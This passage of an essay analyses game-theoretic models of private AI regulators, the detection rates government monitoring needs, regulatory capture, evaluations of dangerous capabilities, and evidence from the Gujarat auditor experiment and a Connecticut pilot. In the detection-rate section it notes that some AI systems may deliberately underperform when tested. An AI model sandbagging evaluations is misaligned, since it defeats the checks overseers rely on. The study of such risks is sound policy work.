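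The market does better below the zone because its regulators give up when they can't deter companies. The modelled government can't do this, which makes the comparison unfair to it in one important respect. A government that inspected every market but withdrew wherever companies stayed unsafe would score 1.00 and 2.00, better than every row of the table. It would need to know whether companies were unsafe, but the vigilant incentive requires that too.

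In another respect, the comparison is generous to the government, because it assumes the government detects unsafe work as well as private regulators do. Hadfield and Clark's main argument for private regulators is that governments lack the technical skill to keep up with AI.

Giving up is also a good rule only if society wants the companies that regulators can't deter to move fast. A detection rate near 0.6 ensures this when disasters hurt only the company responsible. If disasters hurt the public, regulators may abandon markets where unsafe work does great harm, while a strict government would keep catching 60% of the unsafe companies.

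## What the scheme demands of government, and evidence from later models and laws

A vigilant incentive separates good regulators from poor ones only if the government finds the unsafe companies that regulators miss. Bova and colleagues set the model's payoffs as if it always does. They accept that the scheme needs a public body to monitor AI companies alongside the private regulators, but do not work out how good its monitoring must be.

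### What the government must find

Suppose the government finds a miss with probability d. An LQ regulator with VS companies then keeps its payment with probability 1 − d and earns g(1 − d) on average. An HQ regulator earns g − 1, because its companies are safe but good tools cost it 1. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if

g·d > 1.

The payment must exceed 2 if the government finds half of all misses, and 10 if it finds a tenth of them. The payment of 1.2 in the main example works only if the government finds more than 83%. If the government has a separate chance of exposing each of the two companies in a race, the thresholds fall from 2 and 10 to 1.33 and 5.26, because the regulator loses its payment if either company is exposed.

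A government with weak monitoring can compensate by paying regulators more. Regulators respond to differences in earnings, which depend only on the payment g multiplied by the chance of discovery d, whatever the companies do. With the same learning rates, a payment of 12 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery produce the same market as a payment of 1.2 and certain discovery. But the government then pays 12 per company, about a quarter of what a safe company earns, and an LQ regulator with unsafe companies keeps 10.8 of it on average for doing nothing. With payments this large, it is hard to defend a welfare measure that leaves them out. Fining the regulator as well would be cheaper, since a fine of 8.8 on top of the lost payment of 1.2 has the same effect as a payment of 10, but it could deter good regulators.

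This also changes the comparison with direct regulation. Bova and colleagues assume that a government catches 60% of unsafe companies when it inspects them itself, but finds every miss when it supervises private regulators. If it found only 60% of misses, g·d would be 0.72 and the market with a payment of 1.2 would collapse. Restoring the earlier results would require a payment of 2. Misses may be easier to find once a product is in use, but nothing in the model implies this.

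In the 2024 article, Bova and colleagues write that the government must monitor AI incidents in order to withdraw payments. If it learned of unsafe work only through disasters, however, d could be no higher than the disaster risk. That risk is 0.6 in the main example, so the payment would have to exceed 1.67. For a technology with a 1% risk of disaster, the payment would have to exceed 100. The government would also learn of unsafe work only after the harm. It would therefore have to examine companies' work before anything went wrong.

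The government would also have to avoid wrongly withdrawing the payment from HQ regulators. If it did so with probability e, the condition would become g(d − e) > 1. Such mistakes could easily happen if safe companies also had accidents, which the model rules out.

Outside researchers could help look for flaws through the bug bounties that many technology companies already run. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that bounties find flaws consistently for about the cost of a few extra engineers. Bounties also pay the best researchers the most, whereas good regulators in the model start out earning less than poor ones. But Bova and colleagues do not consider bounties a substitute for audits. Bug hunters may overlook problems built into an AI system's design, and they are not asked to show that a company complies with a standard. Companies would also have less reason to invite bug reports if a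 government punished them for what the reports revealed.

### Participation, capture and rival countries

Private firms may not want to be regulators on these terms. In the main example, an HQ regulator earns only 0.2 per company even when companies are safe, so a firm that could earn more elsewhere would stay out. The model avoids the problem by setting outside earnings at zero. Bova and colleagues concede that it would be odd to build a business that one undetected company could ruin. They suggest that governments reward participation as well as performance, and support new entrants so that large regulators don't buy up small ones.

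They also suggest ways the scheme might cost less than the model implies. AI companies might pay more for a prestigious regulator, or for one whose evaluations users trust. If good testing needs very expensive staff and equipment, the government might be able to recognise good regulators in advance and pay only them. However, Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators who are likely to judge them favourably. If leniency brought an LQ regulator extra income of L, g·d would have to exceed 1 + L.

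Regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, is a harder objection to answer. Regulators and companies hire from the same small pool of experts, who may share blind spots, and a company could reward a regulator for approving its system. Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many regulators and overlapping duties is harder to capture than a single public regulator, and that government monitoring makes collusion riskier, but they do not model capture or claim to solve it.

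This defence looks weak given the payoffs. If its rival is safe, a company under an LQ regulator gains 11 per round by being unsafe. It could share that gain with a regulator who stands to lose a payment of only 1.2. A company that chooses its own regulator also needs to win over only that one. Having many regulators helps much less when each company has its own than when several check the same company.

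The model assumes that both companies in a race face the same quality of regulation, which isn't true when regulators differ in quality between countries. Suppose a company with an HQ regulator competes against a foreign company with an LQ regulator. The foreign company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. If the home company is safe, it therefore loses the race and earns −1. If it is unsafe, it has a 40% chance of escaping detection and earns at least 12 on average, even if it never wins after being caught. The HQ regulator therefore no longer deters the home company from being unsafe.

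Bova and colleagues reach a similarly bleak conclusion without this calculation. They expect large economies to avoid rules that put them behind rivals, and they cite research finding that countries have so far agreed on technical standards for AI but not on ethical ones. They reply that each country can set its own targets, and that a regulatory market could help governments make credible promises to one another. This would work only if governments saw the risks similarly. A similar gap in regulation can arise within one country, because large AI companies operate in many markets and a government may overlook the one with the weakest regulation.

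### Measuring how much regulators detect

To set the payment and the penalty, a government needs to know what share of unsafe companies regulators catch. If the scheme works, the government will have few incidents to estimate this from. Bova and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of existing audits in related sectors, or judging regulators by how well they spot small departures from safety standards. The second method is useful only if the skills needed to find small problems also help find large ones. Bova and colleagues also raise but do not answer the objection that a government might learn the true detection rate too late to change course.

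In a later paper, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled the tests themselves. They place an AI system's dangerous capabilities on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level y. Evaluators take the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate. As a system advances from a danger threshold y* to the top of the scale, the chance that the tests never reveal the crossing is

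exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to the top.

Their illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, judging by their figures, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the chance rises to 0.4. If the threshold also moves up into the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 0.8.

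Those chances correspond to detection rates of roughly 0.9, 0.6 and less than 0.2. The 2023 model's main example also has a detection rate of 0.6, but that model keeps the rate fixed. In the later model, Bova and colleagues expect competition to reduce spending on new tests while AI systems become more dangerous, and some systems may deliberately underperform when tested. If the rate in the 2023 example fell from 0.6 to 0.3, companies would become unsafe again even under an HQ regulator, and no payment to regulators could prevent it. The government's own tests would be subject to the same decline.

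The paper supports the 2023 premise that regulators must keep investing, but it tests neither payment and gives no real detection rates. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of tests from published evaluations by the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. They advise dividing spending between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much more severe dangers.

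### Adding users and the media

In other models, regulators have a different reason to do their job, because the public may refuse to use AI that nobody has checked properly. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, companies that decide whether to make it safe, and regulators that decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the system. Without a further incentive, regulators always do better by not enforcing, however severe the punishment for unsafe companies.

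Alalawi and colleagues first add a reward for regulators that do a good job. In the payoffs, this is a bounty that regulators receive only when they catch an unsafe company. In one example, a catch earns a regulator a net 1.5 and enforcement costs 0.5. If all users adopt the technology, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of companies are unsafe, and safety is worthwhile for companies only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This can create an endless cycle in which enforcement makes companies safe, regulators stop enforcing, and companies become unsafe again.

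This partly supports the 2023 finding. The bounty again fails to keep companies safe, but it brings regulation back from time to time instead of almost eliminating it. The results probably differ because companies in this model see and respond to how common enforcement is, whereas a VS company sees whether its own regulator invests and becomes safe as soon as it does.

The second mechanism is closer to a vigilant incentive. Alalawi and colleagues let users see each regulator's reputation and reject AI that a lenient regulator oversees. A regulator now loses its funding, worth 4 in their example, if it doesn't enforce the rules, and keeps it even when no company is breaking them. When enforcement costs 0.5, regulators enforce, companies are safe and users adopt the technology. When it costs 5, more than the funding is worth, the arrangement breaks down. As in the 2023 model, the regulator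 must stand to lose more than good regulation costs. But this mechanism requires users to know which regulators are good, and the vigilant incentive is needed because the government doesn't know this.

Journalists and other commentators might tell them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can either pay to investigate or guess for free. They gain reputation when their recommendation is right and lose it when it is wrong. If guesses are wrong half the time and all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile only when the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to more than twice the cost of investigating.

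The outcome depends on whether commentators investigate companies or regulators. When they report accurately on companies, users avoid unsafe AI, companies make their systems safe, and regulators stop enforcing because they are no longer needed. This suggests that a government might do without private regulators if independent reporting on companies were cheap and accurate. When commentators report accurately on regulators, enforcement usually survives, much as it does when users can see reputations for themselves, though it can fail if enforcement is very expensive and even unsafe AI is slightly useful. This result supports the idea behind the vigilant incentive, since regulators work well when somebody exposes those that don't. Balabanova and colleagues identify the cost of investigation as the main obstacle, and recommend more openness from both companies and regulators.

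Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the game devised by Alalawi and colleagues. They told GPT-4o or Mistral Large the payoffs and assigned it the role of user, developer or regulator for one round or ten. Regulators often enforced the rules more when the reward for catching rule-breakers was higher. In single-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, but moved Mistral Large towards distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation.

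These results are weak evidence for or against the 2023 finding. Buscemi and colleagues did not include a vigilant payment, and they suspect that the language models' choices reflected their training data as well as the payoffs. If two language models choose differently in the same game, neither is a reliable substitute for a real regulator.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

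The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent inspectors repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

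The experiment changed who chooses the regulator, where its fee comes from and how anybody checks its work, all of which Bova and colleagues take as given. Because the researchers changed all three together, the overall result can't show how much each one mattered. The experiment also didn't compare a bounty with a vigilant incentive, but its accuracy payments were closer to a vigilant incentive, since an auditor gained nothing by finding more violations and could lose money by missing one. Unlike a bounty, the payments gave auditors no reason to invent violations.

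The repeated measurements are the most useful precedent for AI because they let the researchers judge auditors without waiting for an accident. A government could repeat a sample of a private regulator's tests in the same way. But an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with standard equipment, while evaluators still disagree about how to test for many dangers from AI.

### Connecticut's pilot and the dispute over who pays

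Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 sets up a pilot of up to five independent verification organisations from July 2027, which would do much the same job as the model's private regulators. The main dispute about such organisations, as with credit ratings, is whether AI developers should hire their own verifiers. LawAI objects because a verifier that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Supporters of regulatory markets, such as Clark and Hadfield, reply that a bad verifier would lose its licence.

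An ordinary fee from a developer works like a flat payment, not a bounty or a vigilant incentive, because a verifier earns it whether or not it invests in good tests. The threat of losing its licence can turn the fee into something like a vigilant incentive, with the profit from future contracts in place of the government's payment. If the state found one miss in ten, that future profit would have to be worth more than ten times the extra cost of good testing, and more still if developers paid extra for leniency.

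Connecticut's pilot would work like a vigilant incentive only if the state looked for dangers that verifiers missed, and verifiers believed they could lose their place over a serious miss. There would be no more than five verifiers, so removing one could leave developers with few alternatives. That would make the threat of removal hard to believe, as it was with the credit rating agencies.
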